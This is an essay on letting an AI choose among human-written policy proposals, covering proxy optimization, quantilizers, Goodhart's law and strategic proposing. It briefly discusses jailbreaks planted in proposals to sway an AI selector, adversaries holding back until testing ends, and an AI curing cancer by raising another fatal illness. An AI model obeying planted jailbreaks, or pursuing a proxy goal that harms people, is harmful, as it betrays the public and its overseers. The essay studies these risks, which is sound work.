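# Strategic proposing when an AI selects from a menu of human proposals

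## What it means for an AI to choose from a menu of human proposals

Strategic proposing means writing a proposal to suit whoever will choose among the proposals, rather than proposing what one thinks best. Grant applicants and bidders for public contracts do it. It is relevant to AI safety because one suggested way to let an AI system take part in public decisions is to have people write the policies and the AI only choose among them.

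A public body, such as a city council, asks for policies to address a problem. Each person or organisation that submits one is a proposer, and the submitted policies make up the menu. An AI, the selector, reads every policy and gives it a score, its own estimate of how good the policy would be. The selector then chooses one policy by a rule that the council set beforehand, and the council carries out that policy. The selector may not write, amend or combine policies, so the city cannot get the best policy unless someone submits it.

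That is a real drawback, and the argument for accepting it is based on what happens when an AI with slightly wrong values is allowed to search without limits.

### Why keep the AI from writing policies

Nobody knows how to write down everything that makes a policy good, so any score leaves some things out and gives others the wrong weight. These errors do little harm when the selector compares a handful of ordinary options, and the most harm when it searches everything anyone could do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, says that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

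The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with a small calculation in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. The best reachable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer whose objective includes only happiness raises x as far as the limit allows, which drives y to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. A society that started with 3 of each, a total of 6, would have been better off without the optimizer.

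The general result comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model. If producing any good takes resources, maximizing a proxy (a measure that stands in for the real goal) drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Neth notes that this can still improve on the status quo. If the same society starts at 2 and 2, maximizing the proxy improves the outcome slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Full optimization makes things worse when the status quo already contains enough of what the proxy omits that losing it would outweigh any gain. A functioning city probably meets that condition.

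Capability makes the problem worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. Without that much information, the agent would do better acting on none at all. The paper's more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law, is that an agent with a modest specification can beat the present level of performance under tight enough constraints. The constraint there is a weaker push toward high-scoring options. A menu serves the same aim by removing options.

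Restricting an AI to a menu of human proposals mostly removes strange options. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. An unrestricted search could find that plan, and a flawed score might rank it first, but a health department would not submit it. People who write policies tend to stay near what others have tried, what the law permits and what their neighbours would tolerate. The scheme is attractive because these habits protect against bad plans even if nobody ever finds the flaw in the selector's values. Because the protection depends on the proposers' habits, those habits are also the place to look for the scheme's weakness.

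### Drawing from the top instead of taking the top

A menu makes bad options rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A selector that always takes the highest score may therefore choose the bad option it overrates most. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and the third is rare, at 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores, which mix acceptability with a spurious quality, are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over ordinary draws, the average acceptability is 0.743, and the score looks informative because higher scores tend to go with higher acceptability. But always choosing the top score selects the rare output, which is the least acceptable of the three.

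The same thing can happen with policies. Suppose a town's selector judges ten plans for the bus network and gives heavy weight to average waiting time. Plan A closes every route with fewer than three buses an hour. The average wait falls because the people who used to wait longest no longer have a bus. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
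| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| True value | −5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A selector that did no optimizing would pick a plan at random, giving each of the ten a one-in-ten chance. This is the base distribution, and the average true value of a plan drawn from it is 3.9. Picking the plan with the highest score gives a true value of −5.

A quantilizer, an idea Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, is a compromise between drawing blindly and taking the top plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, and draws at random from those plans in proportion to their base weights. With q = 0.5 it draws from plans A to E, and the average true value rises to 4.8, higher than with either method. The average falls to 4 with q = 0.3 and to 1.5 with q = 0.2. With q = 0.1 only plan A remains, so the quantilizer makes the same choice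 as a maximizer.

The town cannot see the bottom row, only the average score of the plans in the draw, which rises from 8 to 9 to 9.5 to 10 as q shrinks. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky for this reason. Its designer can keep adjusting a setting in a way that seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, up to a failure that may be sudden.

The random draw provides safety without requiring trust in any particular item. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Formally, the expected harm is bounded, and for q = 0.1 the bound is ten times the expected harm of a blind draw.

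The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems right for an AI acting freely in the world, since someone would have to specify how likely a human would be to take each possible action. A finite menu makes this much easier because the AI can use the submissions, weighted equally, as the base distribution, then sort them by score and draw from the top.

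The menu may not supply a good distribution, however. MIRI warns in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A council that invites proposals every year is playing a repeated game. Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions would come from, and in this case they come from whoever chose to submit proposals.

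### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Plan A is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." More loosely, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimize the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the housing examples illustrate each.

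- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the errors in the measure. The plan with the highest forecast of new homes will usually deliver fewer than the forecast, because a lucky error helped it to the top.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the measure, the relation that held in the ordinary range no longer holds. Adding a few storeys may have lowered rents wherever cities tried it, which says little about a plan for sixty-storey towers on every street.
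- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together, but acting on the measure does not move the goal. Districts that issue many building permits may have cheaper homes, yet a city that prints permits no builder wants will house nobody.
- *Adversarial*: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the measure. A developer who learns that the score counts affordable units splits each flat into two tiny ones.

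No single remedy works for all four kinds of error. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but a selector can allow for it by adjusting high scores down toward typical values. Avoiding causal error requires knowing what actually produces the outcome. The menu and the random draw are meant mainly to address extremal error. The menu limits the choice to familiar kinds of proposals, and the draw makes the most extreme of them unlikely to win.

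The damage from hard selection depends on how large the score's rare errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on this in terms of tails, meaning how often very large values occur. When very large true values are more common than very large errors, selecting harder keeps helping. As the tail of the errors grows heavier relative to that of the true values, selecting harder becomes useless and then harmful. This offers another way to understand the case for a menu of human proposals. Proposals that people write in good faith seldom contain enormous errors in their own favour, but a proposer who looks for such errors could remove this protection.

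Strategic proposing belongs to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant have a simple model of this variant, which applies to a menu almost unchanged. The selector's score equals true value plus an error, X. On an honest menu, X is unrelated to what any proposer wants. A strategic proposer sees how the selector scores before deciding what to put forward. In the model, the proposer ranks candidates by its own goal *multiplied by* X, which favours proposals that serve the proposer and that the selector overrates. This ranking need not correlate with the proposer's goal across all conceivable proposals, but it does among those that survive the selector's cut, because the cut keeps the ones with a high X. The selector's cut therefore helps the proposer achieve its goal, and in the model even weak selection by the proposer is enough.

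They also distinguish agents whose goals diverged from the start from agents whose goals were changed by the reward. They name the second kind after a possibly apocryphal story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. A call for policies could attract the first kind, such as a landlords' association that wants a tenancy rule removed, and the second, such as a consultancy that earns a fee for each winning proposal.

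*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that it refers to agents, whereas at least the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions. The first complaint matters in practice. A crafted proposal is one shaped to raise its score instead of stating the proposer's honest judgment. A housing charity produces one when it rewrites a sound plan in the vocabulary the selector favours, and so does a developer who buries a harmful clause where the selector will miss it. The charity's plan may still be the best on the menu. If a council knows that a proposal was written for the score, it knows where an error may have come from but not how large the error is.

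The arguments for restraint cover this variant less fully than the others. Neth states that his model omits strategic interaction. He finds it a plausible remedy for public policy to optimize gently and stop when things get worse, but he concedes that adversaries could cause the decline, which would then not show whether the optimizing was at fault. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more basic problem that a human judge could not anticipate the flaws in proposals that someone has optimized to look good to that judge. This suggests that the difficulty would remain even if the AI's judgments about value matched a human's perfectly. They add that adversaries have reason to hold back until testing is over. A trial run of the selector on old proposals, or with proposers who have nothing at stake, could therefore go very well and still be weak evidence of how the selector would perform in real use.

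### A city with 1,000 housing proposals

Suppose a city asks for policies to relieve its housing shortage and receives 1,000 proposals, all with equal base weight. The selector is a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so it scores all the proposals, keeps the top 100 and draws one of those at random. Each of the top 100 has a 1% chance of becoming policy, and the other 900 have no chance.

Suppose that 1 honest proposal in 1,000 is disastrous in a way that its author did not notice and the selector cannot detect. It might be a change to the building code that looks like a harmless saving but makes apartment blocks unsafe in a fire. A menu of 1,000 honest proposals should contain about one of these. A selector that always took the top score would enact it if it ranked first. The quantilizer would enact it with a probability of 1% if it ranked in the top 100, and never otherwise. If the flaw does not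 affect its score, the proposal has a 10% chance of ranking in the top 100, so the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, the same as if the selector picked from the whole menu at random.

Those odds are tolerable for many decisions, but they all depend on the one-in-a-thousand figure. That figure describes people who wrote down what they thought best, so it can't be assumed to apply to the 1,000 documents that arrive after the city announces that an AI will read them, score them and draw the winner from the top 100. Human proposals may no longer be mostly safe when the people writing them know that an AI is choosing.

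## Predicting how proposers will respond

Drift is the change in a menu's make-up that comes from proposers responding to the selector. It doesn't require anyone to lie. The argument that it will happen has four premises:

1. Being selected is worth something to the proposer.
2. Proposers can partly predict what will raise the score.
3. Some of the things that raise the score do not raise the true value.
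4. Crafting a proposal costs the proposer less than it gains.

If all four premises hold, a proposer who pursues their own interest will put some work into raising the score that could have gone into improving the policy. Each premise can hold more or less strongly, and weakening any one should reduce the drift.

### What happens when a premise fails

A proposer whose idea is selected may gain a contract, a fee, prestige or the satisfaction of seeing a policy enacted. A retired engineer who posts an idea to the council and forgets about it gains none of these and has no reason to shape the proposal strategically. Proposers who share the public's aims are a harder case. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a principal who must pick one of several projects and depends on an agent who knows what each is worth to both of them. In the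 paper's two-project model, the principal should set a lower bar the more closely the agent's interests match the principal's own.

Proposers with shared aims still have a motive to write their proposals strategically. A housing charity that sincerely believes its plan is best for the city has a public-spirited reason to make that plan win, and so does a rival charity with a different plan. Both may tailor their proposals to score well, although neither would include a clause it knew to be harmful.

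Proposers can usually predict the score to some extent. If they couldn't, crafting a proposal to score well would be guesswork, and they might as well work on the policy itself. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys strategic classification, the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules whose subjects change their features in response. Most models in this field assume that people know the rule exactly. Podimata notes that people seldom do but adapt anyway, and that no single model of partial knowledge has become standard. A council's proposers would at least have seen the call for policies and some past winners.

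The third premise fails if the score rewards only what makes a policy good. Podimata separates causal features, which change the outcome the decision-maker cares about, from proxy features, which don't. A student who studies harder to get into a college becomes a better candidate, while one who switches schools to improve their class rank does not. If the selector rewarded only causal features, proposers could not game the score (raise it without raising the true value) and could compete only by writing policies with higher true value. They might still withhold their best ideas for reasons unrelated to errors in the score.

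Crafting can also take more effort than it is worth, for example if the selector gives credit only for claims with evidence that is hard to fake. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that when the agent can lie freely and the principal has no prior reason to favour any project, no rule does better than picking one at random, because the agent will report whatever gets its own favourite chosen. They also show that a simple cutoff rule does better than a random pick when the agent can hide evidence but not forge it.

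### Dividing effort between the policy and the score

Podimata describes a person's payoff as the value they get from the score minus the cost of changing their features. A similar calculation works for a proposer with limited time. Suppose a consultancy has 20 working days for a housing proposal. It can spend q days on real quality, such as costing the plan and talking to residents, and s days on features that only affect the score, such as echoing the call's wording or adding forecasts in whatever units the selector rewards. Let

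- true value = 10√q
- score = 10√q + k√s

The square roots mean that each extra day of the same kind of work adds less than the day before. The number k measures how much score the consultancy can get from score-only work. It depends on the selector's errors and on how well the consultancy knows them.

A consultancy that wants the highest score spends each day on whichever kind of work raises the score more. At the margin, quality work adds 5/√q per day and score-only work adds k/(2√s) per day. The best response makes these two rates equal, which gives s/q = (k/10)².

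| k | Days on quality | Days on score-only features | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose the consultancy has only a rough idea of what the selector scores highly in the first year, so k is 5. After studying the winners for several rounds, it has a much better idea, and k is 20. Its score-only work rises from 4 days to 16. The score doubles and the true value halves, although the selector hasn't changed and the consultancy is no less honest. A council that looked only at scores would think the proposals were getting better.

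A worse plan can rank higher well before that point. With k at 5, the consultancy's plan scores 50 but is worth 40. A proposer who ignored the score and spent all 20 days on quality would have a plan worth 44.7, but it would rank lower.

Faster crafting has the same effect as better knowledge. Suppose k stays at 5, but a writing tool lets the consultancy do a day's worth of score-only work in a quarter of a day. It now spends 10 of its 20 days on that work and gets 40 days' worth done. The true value is 31.6 and the score is 63.2, just as if k had risen to 10.

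Concern for the public reduces crafting. With k at 20, a proposer who gives true value three times the weight of the score would spend 4 days on score-only features instead of 16, which raises the true value from 20 to 40. The remaining crafting is partly an artefact of the square roots, which make the first hour of crafting extremely productive. In practice, a proposer has to learn something about the selector before crafting helps at all, and many amateurs would never start.

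How much a proposer gains from crafting also depends on the selection rule. Podimata distinguishes models in which people gain from every extra point of score from models in which they care only about passing a threshold. A quantilizer is closer to the second kind, because every proposal of equal base weight in the top fraction has the same chance of being drawn. More crafting therefore helps most when a proposer expects to land near the cut, and not at all when they are sure of making it. But the cut is a rank rather than a fixed score, so if every proposer crafts their way to ten more points, the cut rises by ten points and nobody's chances improve, even though they all spent days crafting.

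### From rewording to giving up

The easiest response is to reword the same policy in terms that the selector rewards. Rewording doesn't make the policy worse, but it does harm when the policy displaces a better one. In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned of a cruder response: if an AI allocates funding, people will plant jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) and demands for money wherever they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports the warning and the replies to it. Buterin is familiar with open funding systems, but his warning is a prediction, not a measurement.

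Changing the content is more serious, because the city may carry out the altered plan. A transport group that knows the selector overrates average waiting time might add closures of infrequent routes to an otherwise sensible plan, or drop a maintenance budget that costs money and doesn't raise the score. Each edit may be small and defensible on its own, and the group may even persuade itself that the selector's weighting is right.

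Some proposers will submit clones, which are near copies of one proposal, to give it more weight. If the base distribution gives every submission an equal chance, ten versions of one plan together have ten times the base weight of a rival's single entry. Clones also let a proposer who is unsure of the selector's preferences try several guesses at once.

Honest proposers may then give up. Suppose a small architecture practice is considering entering the city's housing competition, which received 1,000 proposals and draws one from the top 100. The practice needs 20 days to write a proposal and would value a win as much as 4,000 days of paid work. If it expects a 60% chance of reaching the top 100, where each proposal has a 1% chance of winning, entering is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × 4,000 = 24 days, so it enters. If crafted proposals cut its chance of reaching the top 100 to 30%, entering is worth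 only 12 days, so it does not enter. The menu loses an honest proposal even though nobody altered one, and the loss is hard to notice because there is no submission to examine.

### Withholding the best idea

A proposer may also submit the worse of two ideas. Economists have studied this response more carefully than the others and have found two reasons for it.

The first reason applies even when the chooser judges every proposal perfectly. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a principal who sets the limits within which an agent may choose a project. The principal can check the characteristics of the project that the agent brings, but doesn't know which other projects the agent could have brought. Their motivating example is merger control. Suppose a firm could merge with either of two rivals, with these invented gains:

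| | Firm | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger A | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Merger B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A regulator who cares about total welfare, and approves any merger that increases it, would approve either one. The firm therefore proposes A, and the regulator never hears of B. If the regulator instead blocks every merger that hurts consumers, the firm has to propose B, and the gain in total welfare rises from 6 to 9. A regulator can thus increase total welfare more by applying a different standard. But a firm whose only option is A now proposes nothing, and the gain of 6 is lost.

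Armstrong and Vickers prove that this holds generally. If the agent sometimes has more than one project, the principal should forbid some good projects. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and sometimes the agent will then propose another that is, on average, clearly worth having. The principal should be stricter about projects that give the agent a larger payoff. Under certain technical conditions, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

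Rules that are too strict can discourage an agent who has to work to find projects. In a second version of the model, the principal may even permit some harmful projects to keep the agent searching. A council that tightened its rules against self-serving proposals could lose proposers who would have looked for something better.

Paying proposers for good results can fail, and one reason is that a reward for doing one task well may lead people to neglect others that nobody measures. Armstrong and Vickers cite Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work for this point. It is the same effort problem that the score creates.

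*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) describes an agent who looks for solutions that are good for the agent and that the principal will accept. A quantilizer's cutoff resembles the principal's limits on what to accept. A developers' association with two housing plans, both likely to reach the top tenth, would submit the one that pays its members more. Even if the selector scored that plan correctly, the city could be worse off than if the association had proposed the plan it thought best for the city.

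How bad this can get depends on whether the chooser can verify value. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) summarizes later work on delegated search as showing that a principal who can verify value gets at least a constant fraction of what they would have gotten by searching themselves. The paper then gives an example without verification, in which there are n possible actions and each is worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. The agent's private bias toward each action equals its position in the list, so the agent always gains more from moving one place down the list than from any difference in value. The agent therefore takes the last action allowed, whatever its value. With 100 actions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is valuable, but the principal gets value only 1% of the time. No choice of which actions to allow improves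 on this.

The second reason for withholding, which Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) call pandering in *Pandering to Persuade*, can apply even when the proposer and the chooser rank the projects identically. The two parties disagree only about the outside option of doing none of the projects. The chooser values it because it saves money for other uses, but the proposer gets nothing from it.

Their numerical example is easier to follow as a transport decision. A city can build a tram, improve its buses or keep the money. The tram is worth either 1 or 7 to the city, and better buses are worth either 4 or 6. The two values for each project are equally likely, and one project's value doesn't depend on the other's. Only the adviser knows the actual values. Keeping the money is worth 5.2.

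Suppose first that the adviser always recommends the better project. The tram is better only when it is worth 7, so the city accepts a tram recommendation. The buses are better whenever the tram is worth 1. They are then worth 4 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 5. Because 5 is less than 5.2, the city rejects every bus recommendation and keeps the money.

An adviser who knows that the tram is worth 1 and the buses 4 will therefore not be honest. Recommending the buses gets nothing, and recommending the tram gets 1. Full honesty cannot last, and the two parties settle into the following pattern:

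- The city always accepts the tram, and accepts the buses a quarter of the time.
- If the buses are worth 6 and the tram 1, the adviser recommends the buses, because a quarter of 6 is more than 1.
- If the buses are worth 4 and the tram 1, the adviser expects 1 either way, and recommends the tram a third of the time.

This pandering makes bus recommendations more credible. The adviser holds back some of the weak bus schemes, so the average value of a recommended one rises from 5 to 5.2, which is just enough for the city to accept some of them. But the city sometimes builds a tram worth 1 when both sides would have preferred buses worth 4. Its expected payoff is 5.75, compared with 6 if it always got the better project. If keeping the money is worth more than 5.5, the city ignores the adviser.

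The adviser panders toward the tram even though its average value is lower, 4 against 5. Pandering depends on how good a project looks once somebody has recommended it over the alternative, so a council can't predict it just by asking which kinds of policy look best on average.

If the city could commit in advance to those same acceptance odds, the adviser in this example would have no need to pander. But in the general model, where values can vary continuously, Che and colleagues find that even the best rule without payments leaves some pandering whenever the adviser would not rank honestly without a rule.

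In Che and colleagues' model, the adviser can make any claim without penalty, and the city cannot check it. A selector can check much of a written housing policy, so their result applies only to what the proposer knows but can't prove, such as whether the builder is reliable or the neighbours will accept the plan. Che and colleagues also distinguish pandering from the behaviour in Prendergast's 1993 model, where workers try to guess what their supervisor privately believes, but proposers who face an AI could do both.

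Competition among many proposers might bring out the withheld ideas. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023) offers some support for this. In its model, a principal examines what several self-interested agents propose and takes the best, which secures her at least half the value she would get by choosing from everything the agents know. Che and colleagues suspect the opposite for their own setting, but they leave the question for future work. They suggest that each competitor acts like a better outside option, so a proposer has to pander more to stay in contention, and the chooser may gain by limiting competition. The two settings probably differ because the principal who gains from competition recognizes the best proposal when it arrives, while the city in the transport example does not. If so, more proposers should help a selector where its score is accurate, but could increase pandering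 where the score is wrong.

### The objection that people game human committees too

Applicants to grant panels and planning boards have always tailored their proposals to the people judging them, and all four premises can hold for a committee. Proposers have the same motive when an AI selects. The reason for special suspicion is that an AI selector changes how well proposers can predict the judge and how much they gain by learning to do so.

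An AI selector that stays fixed makes the same errors every year, so what proposers learn about it stays useful. A trick that worked on one proposal will also probably work on similar ones. Lessons about a human committee are less reliable, because its members disagree with each other and may be replaced by next year.

If proposers can get access to the selector or to a model much like it, they can test drafts much faster than they could with human reviewers. An applicant might persuade one former panel member to read one draft, but with a copy of the selector they could score a thousand drafts overnight and submit the highest-scoring one. This search can find scoring errors that benefit the applicant even if nobody, including the applicant, understands them.

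Proposers also have more reason to study a judge that will assess more of their proposals. Suppose a consultancy needs 100 days to learn one judge's weaknesses, and that this knowledge is worth 5 days' pay on each proposal it later writes for that judge. If it will send 10 proposals to a committee, studying that committee earns it only 50 days' pay. If fifty cities use the same AI model and the consultancy will write 200 proposals for it, studying the model earns 1,000 days' pay. Errors that could safely be left uncorrected in any one committee can therefore be worth looking for in a model that many cities share.

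An AI selector also has some advantages over human committees. Committee members have friends, get tired and can be lobbied. Their inconsistency makes them harder to game, but it also leads them to reject good proposals at random. A council that finds an error in its AI selector can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with fifty committees. According to ForkLog, Buterin's preferred alternative is an open market of competing AI models, with a human jury to evaluate them. This would keep the speed of AI judges and reduce the uniformity that makes a single judge worth studying for proposers who want to game it.

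The objection therefore rules out any claim that AI selection creates gaming where there was none, but it doesn't justify assuming that experience with committees predicts how much gaming a fixed AI will attract. Whether that experience is predictive is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how often the selector changes and how freely proposers can test drafts against it.

### The objection that a very capable AI would see through crafting

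Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, replied to Buterin that developers will solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. There is a similar hope for crafting in general, that a selector much more capable than the proposers would notice planted instructions, padded forecasts and contradictions between the summary and the small print.

Making exaggeration impossible might well help the chooser, but only to a limited extent. Goel and Hann-Caruthers's model gives an idea of the size of the benefit. Suppose there are two projects, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the chooser, and the agent's own payoffs are unrelated to these values. If the agent can lie freely, the chooser gets 0.50 on average, the same as from a random pick. A chooser who knew the true values would get 0.67. If the agent can't overstate a project's value, the best rule always allows one project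 and allows the other only when its reported value is at least 0.5, which gives the chooser about 0.56. This closes a little over a third of the gap between 0.50 and 0.67. The rest remains because the agent still chooses its own favourite from the projects the rule allows.

Errors in the selector's values are a deeper problem. In the bus example, Plan A cuts average waiting time by closing every infrequent route. Its author could openly list each closure and estimate how many people will lose their bus. A selector that gives average waiting time too much weight would understand all of this and still rank Plan A first. Because the selector scores proposals by its own values, a proposal that exploits an error in those values looks good to it by definition. More intelligence helps the selector predict Plan A's effects more accurately, but the mistake is in how it values them.

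A selector that knows its values could be wrong, and that proposers are looking for the errors, can treat an unusually high score as a warning and mark it down. This caution might be a partial defense, but it also penalizes plans that score highly because they are excellent. To target the discount better, the selector would need some idea of where its errors lie, and it could then correct those errors directly.

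In his reply to Buterin, Kannan also argued that markets of competing models are weak at choosing which public goods to fund, because there is no correct answer that anyone can check later. The same difficulty applies to a selector's values. Developers can tell when a jailbreak has worked, so they can collect examples and train the model to resist them. But they have no comparable record of which housing policies were best, so an error in the selector's values could remain however much better it gets at catching lies.

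## Estimating how much submissions change when an AI judges them

The four premises imply that a menu will drift, but not how far. The most direct way to measure this is to give comparable people the same task, tell some that an AI will judge the result and others that a person will, and compare what they submit. Two research teams have done this, one with written work and the other with people describing themselves to a recruiter or an admissions office. More evidence comes from real hiring, grant and journal systems, but most of it concerns people who write *with* an AI for human judges.

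### Captions written for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) report a November 2024 experiment in which they paid 208 online workers to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told 105 workers that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both kinds of grader followed the same instructions, scoring each caption from 0 to 3 on each of three qualities (how interesting, effortful and accurate it was), for a maximum of 9.

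Workers got $8 for taking part and $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 would create much the same incentive. Paying by rank also means that any difference between the groups can't be explained by workers trying less hard for a grader they expected to be lenient.

ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, including those written for the other kind of grader.

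| | Workers expecting ChatGPT | Workers expecting a graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average writing time, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The researchers used pasted text as their main sign that a worker had outside help, such as a chatbot. Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their work pasted text about twice as often, which explains why they wrote faster.

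The grades are harder to interpret, because ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, even though their writers could tailor them, while the students slightly preferred those same captions. Length explains part of this. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to a student's grade and about half a point to ChatGPT's, and the captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer. Length alone should have earned them about 0.22 points more from the students and 0.11 more from ChatGPT, but the students gave them only 0.10 more and ChatGPT gave them 0.27 less. For captions of equal length, both kinds of grader therefore gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues put the loss at 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely grades spread), depending on the grader and on how they set up the model.

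This may not be a real loss of quality. The announced grader led people to write longer captions, and a longer caption may describe more of the picture. A council that cares about each submission as a whole would look at the grades before any adjustment for length, and the graders disagree on those. The tests of the unadjusted differences also appear to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, although only 208 people wrote them, so these differences are less certain than they look. The length-adjusted estimates account for captions written by the same person.

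ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it whether or not they were pasted, so outside help doesn't explain the difference. Almog and colleagues suggest that people care more about a person's approval than about ChatGPT's. On a five-point scale of how happy a high grade made them, workers averaged 4.41 if a person was grading and 4.09 if ChatGPT was. If this is right, an AI judge could make some submissions worse even if nobody tries to exploit it. A housing charity would still want its plan to win, but a resident who writes to the council partly to be heard might put less work into something only an AI will read.

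### Applicants who expect an AI to favour analysis

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In most of the studies, the researchers told people that either an AI or a person would assess them for a job, a college or a research panel, and measured whether they presented themselves as analytical or intuitive. People who expected an AI to assess them emphasized their analytical side and played down their intuition.

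Many of these applications were imaginary, but one study offered a real place in a pool of research participants. Its 1,789 applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes added up to 10 if all four came first and 26 if all four came last. The median total was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a reliable but small difference.

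The team also advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site. Among 278 applicants, those who expected an AI to judge them rated themselves 4.41 on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a person. This is weaker evidence because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

In another of their studies, people who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 on a seven-point measure of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did. This partly supports the objection that people also tailor their proposals to committees, and it gives a rough idea of how much an AI might add to that effect.

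In the same study, people who expected an AI judge also reported less creativity, less willingness to take risks, less effort, and less attention to ethical and social considerations. These comparisons were exploratory and need to be replicated. If they hold up, they would matter a great deal for policy, because someone who expects an AI judge might write a housing plan with detailed cost forecasts but little about the tenants it would displace.

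The paper also reports that 27% of this study's participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. This is the share who would pass under AI assessment but not under human assessment if a hypothetical employer accepted people scoring above 6 on the seven-point self-description. The paper reports a similar pattern with other cutoffs. The figure is not a net change, because it leaves out anyone who would pass only under human assessment. Some people near the cutoff would probably have crossed it even with the same assessor, because participants gave their two self-descriptions at least four days apart.

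Even so, a cutoff can turn a small average shift into a large change in who gets through. In the team's college-admission study, people who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical by 0.44 of a standard deviation. Suppose the selector's scores rose by that much for half of the city's 1,000 housing proposals and stayed the same for the rest. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve, about 69 of the top 100 proposals would come from the half that rose. A council that looked only at the average score would see a modest change, but the quantilizer would draw from a very different group of proposers.

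Giving a person the final say reduced the effect but did not remove it. When Goergen and colleagues told applicants that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision, the median rank total was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

### Drift caused by mistaken beliefs

Applicants in the college-admission study expected the AI to prefer analytical people, although nobody had told them so. When they rated how strongly their assessor would favour analysis over intuition on a seven-point scale, the average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Two later experiments tested whether this belief caused the change in behaviour. In one, the researchers asked people to consider that the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and people then described themselves as about as analytical as they did with a human assessor.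 In the other, people wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, then presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

The extra writing drove some participants away. In the first of these experiments, 196 people dropped out of the group with the writing task, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. The results still suggest that people were responding to what they believed about the AI.

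The graduate students rewarded extra caption length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did, so workers may have misjudged their human graders when they kept captions short for them. Almog and colleagues suspect that the workers expected a person to prefer concise writing.

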